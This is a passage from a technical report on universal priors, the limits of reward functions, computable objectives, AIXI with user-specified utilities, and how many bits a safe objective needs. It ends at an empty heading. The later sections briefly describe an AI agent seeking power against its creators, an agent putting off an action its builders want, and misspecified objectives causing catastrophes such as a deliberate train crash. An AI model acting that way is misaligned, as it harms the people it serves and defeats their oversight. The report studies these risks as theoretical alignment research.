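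Hutter had already published similar constructions for priors that programs can compute. One of them divides the whole numbers into blocks, with block n running from 2ⁿ⁻¹ to 2ⁿ − 1. The block has 2ⁿ⁻¹ members, so the least probable has a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ under the old prior. A new prior gives that number a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)) and the rest of the block zero. The new probabilities add up to 1. In block 20, the chosen number becomes at least 1,248 times as probable as before, and the factor keeps growing in later blocks. A program that computes the old prior exactly can be extended to compute the new one, and Hutter concludes that no computable prior dominates all computable priors.

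This construction doesn't work against the Solomonoff prior, because programs can approximate that prior only from below. A program can confirm that M(x) is above a threshold, but it can't generally confirm that M(x) is below one, because the lower bound may still rise. So a program can't reliably find the improbable numbers that the construction requires.

### A device that decides every truth

Dai's companion argument comes from an earlier post, *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), which imagines aliens who sell black boxes that can tell whether any program halts. Scientists test a free sample and find no mistakes. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives such boxes zero probability. It therefore concludes that the sample has been right by pure luck, whereas most people would eventually believe the aliens.

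A prior based on a stronger language can allow for the box. Dai had suggested a prior that gives each description in set theory a weight of n^−ℓ, where ℓ is the number of symbols in the description and n is the number of symbols in the alphabet. However, Tarski's theorem implies that a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory has no finite description in set theory, so this prior gives it zero probability. A stronger language would have the same problem with a device that decides every statement in that language. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, and Dai thinks we should consider such devices very unlikely but not impossible.

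Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected in the comments on the 2012 post that the device may be inconceivable. If it could answer every question about the universe, it would have to answer questions about its own answers, which leads back to the liar paradox. Dai replied that the device only has to decide the statements of one particular language, and that describing the universe containing the device would require a stronger language.

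Another commenter argued that an agent with the Solomonoff prior could learn to use the halting box. It could assume that a program will never halt if the box reports this, and give every other program a small chance of halting at each step. This strategy is computable, so the prior already includes it and would give it more weight if it kept working. The prior assigns zero probability to the infinite list of correct answers, but a positive probability to any finite part of that list. Dai's fraud detector could therefore rely on the box for every practical purpose without accepting that the box is always right.

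It isn't obvious that people could justify a stronger belief. In his 2008 post *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes the answers to halting problems. Someone who couldn't already solve those problems couldn't tell from watching the light that its answers were true.

### Do uncomputable descriptions count?

The most direct reply to the Berry-style argument is that Dai's phrase doesn't count as a description of x under the Solomonoff prior, because nobody can use it to compute x. Dai agreed, but said that a correct prior should give x more probability anyway. When another commenter asked why, he answered that we can't rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find x and show it to us. His argument has little force for someone who is certain that physics is computable. For anyone else, its force depends on how much probability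 they should give to uncomputable physics, and the argument doesn't include a figure for that.

Demski first suspected that x isn't well defined, because if P is meant to cover every language, the phrase defining x refers to all levels of Tarski's hierarchy and so belongs to none of them. Dai replied that x is well defined for any particular well-defined P. Demski accepted this and added that, under existing solutions to the paradoxes, a prior for all levels at once wouldn't be well defined either. He expected any better solution to the Berry paradox to work for Dai's version too.

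Yudkowsky defended the Solomonoff prior by arguing that it only has to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and doesn't assume that the universe is computable. A person's reasoning about uncomputable physics is presumably itself a computation, so the prior already includes it.

Dai tried to construct a case where a computable predictor does better than one based on the Solomonoff prior. In this case, a being that can solve the halting problem works out which symbol the prior makes more likely and always shows the other one. A predictor that guesses the more likely symbol is wrong every time. The rule "always guess 0" is right whenever that predictor guesses 1, which happens infinitely often.

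Yudkowsky replied that it is better to score the probabilities than to count wrong guesses. Under a logarithmic score, a predictor that gave probability q to the symbol that appears loses −log₂ q bits, so it loses one bit if q is one half. If a rival predictor's program is K bits long, dominance ensures that the Solomonoff prior's total loss never exceeds the rival's by more than about K bits, even on an uncomputable sequence. Yudkowsky expected the prior's probabilities to approach 50% against the hostile being, so that it would do only finitely worse than a predictor that treats the sequence as fair coin tosses.

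### Busy Beaver bets

Dai accepted this guarantee for predictors that state their probabilities in a form a program can compute. But he pointed out that a person can also reason about probabilities they can't compute. Suppose someone believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and that a correct guess of 0 pays BB(101). To complete the example, let a correct guess of 1 pay 1. The expected values are:

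- for guessing 0, BB(101)/BB(100), which is more than 1 because BB(101) is larger than BB(100);
- for guessing 1, 1 − 1/BB(100), which is less than 1.

The person has no way to work out either number, but can easily prove that guessing 0 is better.

Demski suggested calling such beliefs incompletely specified distributions, because the person can prove only some facts about the probabilities from their axioms. He wasn't sure how they could guide action when the expected value is unknown. Dai answered that a choice requires only a proof that one expected value is higher. He conceded that some choices will have no proof either way, and that he had no theory of how to make them. He also noted a similarity to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that changes its own strategy when it can prove the change is an improvement. Dai wanted a machine that could also adopt changes that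 are only likely to help.

Yudkowsky asked whether the Solomonoff prior fails only against a more intelligent adversary or also in some more natural case. Dai offered a game based on a fixed sequence of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 1/2¹⁰⁰ whatever the symbol is.

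Someone who knows how the sequence works should always bet on 1, except perhaps in the first few rounds. They can't predict when the next 0 will come, and betting on 0 until it does would mean giving up 1/2¹⁰⁰ every round. The runs soon become so long that these small amounts add up to far more than 1.

An agent with the Solomonoff prior bets on 0 whenever it assigns 0 a probability above 1/2¹⁰⁰. If the last run had B ones, it bets on 0 roughly when the new run reaches a length that a program of under 100 bits can compute from the earlier runs, such as 2B or 3B² + 4. Once the runs are long enough, the true length is never one of these, so the bets lose. Every new run brings more losing bets, so the total loss grows without limit.

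The agent still gets nearly all of the available money. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ programs are shorter than 100 bits, and each losing bet costs 1/2¹⁰⁰, so by this rough count the agent loses less than 1 per run. Dai anticipated the complaint that the losing bets become too rare, and described another sequence that grows much more slowly, in which each new number is the smallest that takes more than 100 bits to compute from the earlier ones.

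Yudkowsky didn't respond to these examples in the thread. Neither example needs an adversary, but both sequences come from functions no program can compute. In a computable universe, nobody could run the first game for long, because they would have to know the Busy Beaver numbers.

### Probabilities for sentences about numbers

The Solomonoff prior gives probabilities to strings of data, but scientific hypotheses are sentences, and many of them involve arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study priors over such sentences. They start from two demands by the philosopher Hilary Putnam: the language should be rich enough for science, and the probabilities should be accessible to whoever uses them. These demands conflict once the language contains arithmetic.

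Their first theorem is that no formula of arithmetic can define a prior that gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. If one did, another formula could define arithmetical truth by picking out the sentences with probability 1, which Tarski's theorem rules out. A 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir requires priors of this kind.

We could instead require a probability of 1 only for sentences that follow from the usual axioms of arithmetic. But many frameworks add a natural condition: as n grows, the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has a given property should approach the probability that some number does. Mercier and colleagues prove that this condition brings back the original problem. The axioms settle every individual calculation, and the condition then fixes the probabilities of sentences containing "some" and "all". The prior therefore gives every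 arithmetical truth a probability of 1 and every falsehood 0, so it can't be definable in arithmetic.

Dropping the condition and requiring certainty only about provable sentences makes definable priors possible. To construct one, Mercier and colleagues go through all the sentences in order, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case they accept its negation. Accepted sentences get a probability of 1 and the rest get 0. Averaging several such priors, each built from different assumed observations, gives probabilities between 0 and 1 that evidence can change. By Tarski's theorem, some arithmetical truths must still have a probability below 1.

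These priors can be defined but have little practical use. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right probability, but it can't tell when the guesses have settled or how far off a guess is. Mercier and colleagues prove that no prior of this kind can be computed, or even reliably approximated from above or below. If one could, a program could use it to construct a complete and consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms, which would contradict Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

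Gaifman and Snir had proposed a different restriction. They called a prior definable if a formula of arithmetic gives its values for simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", which contain numerals but no other arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues object that this abandons the rich language Putnam wanted. They suggest exploring priors with less logic built in. An agent with such a prior would have to accept B after learning A and "A implies B", but it wouldn't have to know every theorem in advance.

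### From beliefs to objectives

Dai, his critics, and Mercier and colleagues all write about beliefs. None of them argues that the same limits apply to objectives, so this report's comparison is an inference from their work.

A prior's probabilities must add up to 1 across all outcomes. If there are infinitely many outcomes, some must have almost no probability, which is why Dai's x always exists. Utilities don't have to add up to a fixed total. Under the rule "n paperclips are worth n", the only outcome worth less than 1/3↑↑↑3 is having no paperclips, which is correctly valued at 0.

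A universal prior must also give reasonable weight to every outcome that is simple to describe, since any of them might turn out to be real. A utility function doesn't need to, because an outcome can be simple to describe and still be worthless. Dai's argument therefore doesn't show that a finite objective must leave out some outcome or give it the wrong value.

The argument does apply to an agent that is unsure which objective is correct and gives each candidate a probability. Those probabilities form a prior over objectives, so the list has a first objective with probability below 1/3↑↑↑3. If that objective is correct, the agent will almost ignore it, even though the agent can state it.

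An agent's beliefs also limit how much its objective can influence what it does. Suppose all utilities are between 0 and 1. If an outcome has a probability of at most 1/(3↑↑↑3) whatever the agent does, the utility assigned to it can change an action's expected utility by no more than that. That utility can therefore affect the agent's choice only between actions that are otherwise almost exactly tied.

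An outcome with a probability of zero has no influence on an agent's choices. For example, the objective "a universe with a device that decides every statement of set theory is worth 1, and any other universe is worth 0" covers every universe, if it is written in a language strong enough to express it. But an agent with Dai's set-theoretic prior gives universes with such a device a probability of zero, so every action has an expected utility of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

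If an agent's utilities have no upper limit, extremely improbable outcomes may determine its choices, as in the earlier gamble on BB(100) paperclips. Its expected utilities may not even be finite.

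## Scoring whole histories with rewards and programs

An agent's expected utilities may be finite or infinite, depending on its beliefs and the scores its objective can give. The language used to specify the objective limits those scores. Reinforcement learning usually uses a language that allows only a reward for each step. A wider language allows any program that reads a history and computes a score. The widest considered here consists of formulas, which can define scores that no program can compute. A wider language can express more preferences, but makes it less certain that the agent can evaluate its options or that a best option exists.

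### Rewards for single steps

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test a precise version of it for finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current step. One kind of task they study is a list of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if the acceptable policies tie for the highest value and every other policy has a lower one. They prove that some tasks have no such reward function.

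One of these tasks is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. A simpler version shows why it fails. Suppose an agent alternates between rooms A and B whatever it does, and leaves each room by the left or the right door. We want it to go always left or always right. There are four policies, LL, RR, LR and RL, where the first letter is the door it takes in room A. If the agent starts in A, a policy's value is (a + γb)/(1 − γ²), where a and b are the rewards for the doors it takes in A and in B. It follows that

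V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL),

because each of the four possible rewards appears once on each side. If LL and RR both have the highest value, LR and RL must add up to twice that value, so they have it too. Relaxing the tie doesn't help. If LL and RR were both better than LR and RL, the two sums would differ.

A blog post with the same title, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), describes a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't show that.

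Step rewards give a value to every endless history of the two rooms, but those values can't separate consistent policies from inconsistent ones. This failure is unrelated to the number of outcomes.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem as if every finite environment had such a task, but the original theorem is only that some do. An environment with a single state has none, because a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always works.

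Still, inexpressible tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. But the designer needs to know the environment, because a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them.

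The two-room task becomes expressible if the agent's state includes its last move. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for repeating that move and 0 for changing it. A reward machine achieves the same thing by adding a small memory to the objective. It has a finite set of internal states, rules for moving between them as the agent acts, and a reward for each transition. Three internal states are enough here: no move yet, last move left, and last move right.

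### What step rewards assume

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences step rewards can represent. They start from preferences over gambles on finite histories and use the four standard conditions of expected utility theory:

- the agent can compare any two gambles;
- its preferences don't run in a circle;
- mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better;
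- if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under these conditions the preferences have a utility function u, and rewards can always reproduce it if they can depend on the entire past. The reward for each step is the change in u that the step causes. Computing this reward may require the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, to remember everything that has happened.

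For rewards that depend only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there are step rewards r and discounts γ with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

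The formula fails in the two rooms because the first step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. After a move to the left, another left is better than a right, so u(left) must be larger than u(right). After a move to the right, the same reasoning requires u(right) to be larger than u(left).

Abel and colleagues also counted tasks that distinguish between policies only by what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues excluded these tasks because the policies produce identical histories, so a preference over histories cannot distinguish them.

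Some familiar objectives violate the earlier conditions instead. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its expected energy balance at zero or above. Plan A delivers one parcel with a balance of 0. Plan B delivers three with a balance of −1, which breaks the constraint, so A is better. Plan C delivers nothing but has a balance of +1. A coin toss between B and C delivers 1.5 parcels on average with an expected balance of 0, while a coin toss between A and C delivers only 0.5, so mixing in C reverses the preference. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained objectives don't always count as goals in their sense.

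People can dispute whether that is a defect of the objective or of the conditions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the fourth condition, which fails for an agent that puts safety before any amount of money. It describes when such preferences need a reward made of two or more numbers that the agent compares in order of priority. The best policies for these rewards keep many of the convenient properties of the best policies for single-number rewards, unlike those for constrained objectives.

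Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that rewards made of several numbers can characterize every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In the two rooms, for example, the first number could be positive for going left in A and negative for going left in B, with weights that cancel the discounting, and the second could have the opposite signs. Only LL and RR keep both totals at zero or above.

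### Programs that score a history

A designer who doesn't want to break a task into step rewards can write a program that scores the whole history. Since a history may be endless, the program also receives a margin of error. It reads enough steps to print a number within that margin of the true score, then halts.

Discounted rewards fit this description because the program can stop reading once the remaining steps can't add more than the margin of error, as in the earlier example of a discounted button.

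If a program can compute a score, the influence of later events on that score must fade in a similar way. Suppose the program computes the score to within ε and halts after reading N steps of a history. It prints the same number for any other history that begins with those N steps, so the true scores of the two histories differ by at most 2ε. Events in the far future can still affect the score, but for any positive amount, each history has a point after which events can't change the score by more than that amount. Mathematicians call this property continuity.

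If each step has only finitely many possible states and actions, the same cut-off works for all histories. Suppose no such cut-off existed. Then for every length, the program would still be reading after some opening stretch of that length. These stretches form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point, and such a tree must contain an endless path. The program would never halt on that path, so it wouldn't compute the score.

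These scores therefore have an upper and a lower limit. With a margin of error of 1, the program prints only finitely many numbers, one for each possible stretch of history up to the cut-off, and every score is within 1 of at least one of them.

The cut-off also makes such objectives learnable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that for any computable objective, an agent learning about its environment by trial and error can use some algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The computation this takes has a limit that depends only on the accuracy required, the acceptable risk of failure and the numbers of states and actions. They had earlier proved that there is no such guarantee for some objectives written in temporal logic, a language with words such as "always" and "eventually". Continuity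 is enough to make an objective learnable, but some objectives without it are learnable too.

Yang and colleagues also let one program apply to many environments. The program scores features such as "goal" and "fire", and a separate labeling function identifies which states of a particular environment have them, so a new environment requires new labels but not a new objective.

### The button that nobody may ever press

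A formula can define a score that jumps depending on whether an event ever happens, no matter how far in the future it might occur. In the full version of Demski's button example, from *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an agent gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. This rule fits on one line and assigns a score to every history.

No program can compute that score for every history, because the first press might come after the program stops reading. That press changes the score by 20 however late it comes, so the score isn't continuous.

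A program can still approximate the score from below by reporting −10 until it finds a press and 10 from then on. It eventually gives the right score for every history, but as long as there has been no press, it can't confirm that −10 is final.

The long-run average reward, a standard objective in reinforcement learning, is discontinuous too, because no finite stretch of history affects it. Subramani and colleagues give an example where two policies repeat the same action endlessly and differ only in actions they take at most once. The average reward can't distinguish these policies, but discounted rewards and the temporal-logic formula "eventually reach this state" can. Such a formula is only true or false, however, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst when the policies and the environment are deterministic. A formal language and step rewards may therefore each express preferences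 that the other can't.

Demski concludes that we should stop requiring an agent to evaluate complete worlds. He prefers a framework named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which gives a probability and an expected value to events such as "I press the button tomorrow". The value of an event must equal the average of the values of the cases it divides into, weighted by their probabilities. Dividing events into smaller cases need not end in complete descriptions of worlds.

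Suppose the agent gives a probability of ¼ to pressing on day 1, ⅛ to pressing on day 2 and so on, and ½ to never pressing. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the chance that it will ever press falls to ⅓ and its expected utility to about −3.3. After two days they fall to ⅕ and −6. Since pressing is worth 10, the agent should press at once. A short program can calculate these probabilities and expected utilities, though no program can compute the score for every history.

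A reviewer of the post replied that the expectations may be uncomputable too. Suppose coin tosses select a program at the start, and someone presses the button on day n if that program halts after exactly n steps. We can compute the probability of any finite stretch of history. But the probability that anyone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, called Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Demski's approach therefore works only when the expectations the agent needs are easier to compute than the score.

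Demski would like to base the approach on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. But he acknowledges that when waiting has some real benefit, an agent using this method might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it. He considers this an alignment problem because the people who built the agent might strongly object.

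In the comments, one critic called discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated, and pointed out that they may have no optimal policy. Discontinuity does remove the guarantee of one. The optimal policy for the button as Demski describes it is to press now, but the earlier variant, where a press at step n is worth 10 − 1/n, has no optimal policy. Demski answered that he wanted to allow every coherent preference to avoid ruling out any that humans have. Some human preferences do seem discontinuous, such as the wish that a disease never return. In practice, though, a discounted version that gives great weight to the next million years would probably lead to much the same behavior.

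### Scores with no upper limit

The rule "n paperclips are worth n" has a different weakness. Each score is easy to compute, but there is no highest one. (The earlier proof that computable scores have limits doesn't apply, because it assumed finitely many possibilities at each step, and the number of paperclips can be any whole number.)

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (De Blanc, 2018) studies an agent whose environment takes a whole number as input and returns another, which determines the agent's utility. Like the Solomonoff prior, the agent's prior gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits the evidence. De Blanc proves that a computable utility function then has finite expected values if and only if it is bounded, meaning it has an upper and a lower limit.

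We can see why by looking for outcomes that are both valuable and simple to describe. For any whole number k, a program can go through the possible outcomes until it finds one worth at least 4ᵏ. Apart from k, the program has a fixed length of c bits, and writing k so that the computer can tell where it ends takes about 2 log₂ k bits. If a description of ℓ bits gets a probability of about 2^−ℓ, the outcome's probability is at least about 1/(2ᶜ × k²). It therefore contributes at least

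4ᵏ / (2ᶜ × k²)

to the expected utility. If c is 1,000, this is about 4 for k = 510 and about 4 million for k = 520, and it keeps growing. A sum with infinitely many terms above 1 has no finite total.

De Blanc's own proof also covers priors that penalize complexity far more severely, as long as some program can compute a positive lower bound on each hypothesis's probability. Values that grow as 4ᵏ may grow too slowly for such a prior, so he uses outcomes whose values grow like the Busy Beaver function, which eventually exceeds every function a program can compute.

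*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2018) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. If a program can find perceptions that guarantee a utility above any given level, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If a program can also find equally extreme losses, the expected utility is always undefined. Evidence can't solve the problem, because some computable environments fit everything the agent has seen and still lead to enormous utilities later.

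The agent then can't use expected utility to choose between policies, even though its objective gives every outcome a definite value. De Blanc suggests four ways out:

- a utility function that depends on something other than the agent's perceptions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply and the answer depends on the function;
- an uncomputable utility function, such as one that values a sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity;
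- a prior that excludes some computable environments;
- a bounded utility function, which he calls the simplest approach and which always has finite expected values.

Whether the complexity example works depends on the prior. De Blanc's sample prior gives the ith program on a list a weight of 2^−i, which shrinks so fast that the average complexity is finite. If a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ instead, the expected utility is infinite. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, each with a program of about n + 2 log₂ n + c bits, so together they have a probability of at least about 1/(2ᶜ × n²). Most of them have a complexity of about n, so strings of length n add roughly 1/(2ᶜ × n) to the average. The sum of these contributions grows without limit because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does.

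Bounding the utility function works for any prior, but it changes the agent's attitude to risk. For example, suppose n paperclips are worth n/(n + 1). More paperclips are still always better, and every outcome is worth less than 1. But nine paperclips are worth 0.9, and a 50% chance of BB(100) paperclips is worth less than 0.5, so the agent would rather have the nine for certain. A different bounded function could make the agent take that gamble, but with any bounded function it would turn down some gambles of this kind, however large the prize.

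### AIXI with other objectives

The best-known agent with a universal prior is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers a vast class of environments, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, updates the weights as it learns, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. No program can compute its choices exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that even in theory, a badly chosen universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

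AIXI's environment sends it rewards along with observations, so its objective is to receive large numbers. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe that this could lead AIXI to seek power to the detriment of its creators, whatever rewards they chose to give. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward total with a utility function that the user can specify, which can be any continuous function from histories to non-negative numbers. The environment no longer has to supply rewards.

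Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter assume finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, which also makes any continuous function bounded. The infinite expected utilities in de Blanc's theorems therefore can't arise. Their framework excludes the undiscounted button and an unlimited paperclip count but admits discounted versions of both.

A universal prior includes hypotheses that predict only part of a history. The program behind such a hypothesis may print a thousand observations and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can filter these programs out. The probabilities of all the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1, and the agent needs a way to assign value to the missing probability.

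When a hypothesis's probabilities add up to less than 1, the missing probability could be the chance that the history ends, which many researchers equate with the agent's death. The utility function must then score finite histories too. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing probability may instead reflect ignorance, because the hypothesis has stopped making predictions. On that view, the agent considers every way of completing the probabilities and uses the one that gives the lowest expected utility. The Choquet integral, which averages utilities when probabilities don't add up to 1, calculates this value.

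The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, a probability of one half is missing. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. If the missing probability means death, the chance of still receiving rewards at step t is also 1/2ᵗ, so always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, and action 1 is better.

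If the missing probability means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst rewards the framework allows. Since every reward is 1 or 2, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3 (1 for the guaranteed minimum plus ⅓ for the chance of extra rewards), so action 2 is the better choice. If the lowest possible reward were 0, the two interpretations would agree, because the worst continuation would give no reward, as death does. When all rewards are negative, an agent that equates missing probability with death may try to die, because death ends the negative rewards.

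The ignorance interpretation also has a computational advantage. Suppose the utility function is continuous and a program can approximate both it and the probabilities from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can then approximate from below both the expected utility of a policy and the highest expected utility that any policy achieves. This can fail under the death interpretation, for example when some rewards are negative.

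An approximation from below isn't enough to choose the best action. The estimates for two actions may both keep rising, and the agent can't tell when the higher one will stay higher. Earlier research showed that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal version of AIXI, although the program can't detect when this has happened. Wyeth and Hutter say that their theorem doesn't directly improve on this result. The obstacle is mainly the agent's beliefs, since it remains even when the utility function is easy to compute.

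Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. They see no inherent reason why an ignorant agent should assume the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead. They also plan to study utility functions that are harder to compute than the ones their theorem covers.

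## How many bits a safe objective needs

Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that pursues whatever utility function its user supplies, including a wrong one. Such an objective may cover every outcome, but the value it gives an outcome is correct only if it matches what its designers want.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. If both trains turn, they crash.

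| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's objective covers all four outcomes and is wrong about only one, but it ranks that one highest, so the agent causes a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that one error can be enough in any finite world where people value some states more than others and rate none as perfect. With thirty switches, one wrong value among 1.07 billion settings could be fatal.

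An objective can also include the right goods but weigh them wrongly. In a second example, a restaurant's owners and its AI agent both value the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the agent gives too much weight to meals, its best option may be to serve as many as possible and disregard satisfaction altogether.

These results show that some disastrous objectives pass a strict test of similarity to human values. They don't show how often training would produce one, and Cross and colleagues expect the most natural objectives that pass such a test to be well aligned. Estimating how much a designer has to communicate to get a good result on average requires a measure of information.

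### Mutual information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two uncertain quantities X and Y,

I(X; Y) = the sum of P(x, y) × log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] over all pairs of values x and y.

Suppose a designer is equally likely to consider an outcome good or bad, and the agent's objective agrees with the designer 90% of the time in either case. The two kinds of agreement each have a probability of 0.45, and the two kinds of disagreement each have a probability of 0.05. If the objective were independent of the designer's opinion, all four would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information between the two is therefore 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the objective always agreed and 0 if it agreed half the time.

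Mutual information is different from description length. A neural network with random weights might take a terabyte to store, but it has no mutual information with anyone's preferences. Description length does set an upper limit on mutual information, since an objective stored in n bits can't carry more than n bits of information about anything.

### A message from the designer

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use mutual information to study how much a designer must tell a very capable agent. They consider what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome and not the actions that led to it. The true reward function, r\*, gives each outcome a number from −1 to 1 that reflects what the designer wants. The designer sends the agent a k-bit message about r\*, which the agent uses to construct a proxy reward function,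 r̂. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

A k-bit message must satisfy k ≥ I(r\*; r̂), because it can't carry more than k bits of information and the agent can't add information about r\* by processing it. If the message length can vary, its average can be slightly below the mutual information. For a million bits of mutual information, the average must still be at least 999,978 bits.

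In this model, r̂ gives a reward to every outcome by definition, so the objective cannot fail to refer to an outcome. The agent can go wrong only because some of those rewards are inaccurate.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines. The upper one, V₀, is the highest expected true reward a policy can get when it is chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless.

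The lower baseline, V̄, is the expected true reward when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. If some unrelated functions give better results than others, the baseline uses the best one. A superintelligent robot with such an objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The designer sets a safety threshold, V†, between the two baselines, and performance below it is catastrophic.

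In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) call this kind of lower baseline problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They say an early version of the first paper used it. They instead compare the value of deploying no agent with the value of a sequence of states that is unrelated to human preferences and has the simplest possible probability distribution. Performance is ½-catastrophic if it falls at least halfway from the first value to the second. In their example of a 48-by-48 grid, the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so any value up to 3.9 is ½-catastrophic.

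They illustrate the new definition with the computer game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells. A Python expression of twelve symbols can give every arrangement of blocks the same probability, and a random arrangement almost certainly contains no city. They argue informally that no program that short could describe a good city either, though they acknowledge that this depends on the programming language. A short rule for scoring states could still rank good cities highly.

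### The lower bound

The theorem in the first paper also depends on how easily an agent can bring about particular outcomes. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can produce it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent knows its environment and maximizes expected proxy reward exactly, with a best policy always available and a fixed rule for breaking ties;
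- the designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it carries no information about the environment beyond what r\* itself carries;
- there are countably many outcomes, policies and possible environments;
- V̄ is at least 0, and V† is at least q = V̄ + σ/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the lower baseline;
- the true rewards are independent of which outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, the agent can bring about;
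- the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same probability distribution.

If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D,

where D = V† × log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) × log₂[(1 − V†)/(1 − q)]. The quantity D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is roughly V† times the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, if safe outcomes are rare.

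A simple case based on theirs shows why the bound multiplies D by 1/p. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and has a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the environment makes just one group attainable, so each outcome has an attainability of one in a million. The designer wants an average reward of at least ½ but doesn't know which group will be attainable. The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of the million groups.

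Identifying a safe outcome in one group takes about ten bits, because one in a thousand is safe. Succeeding only half the time takes about four. The designer must therefore provide about 4 million bits in total. (This calculation uses V̄ in place of q, which is valid in the simple case. The general formula gives about half as much.)

The designer could meet the target with a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes that the proxy ranks above everything else. A list of about 700,000 outcomes has an even chance of including at least one that is attainable. It takes about 8 million bits, or one megabyte, so the bound is not far below what this simple method needs.

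### The coding agent

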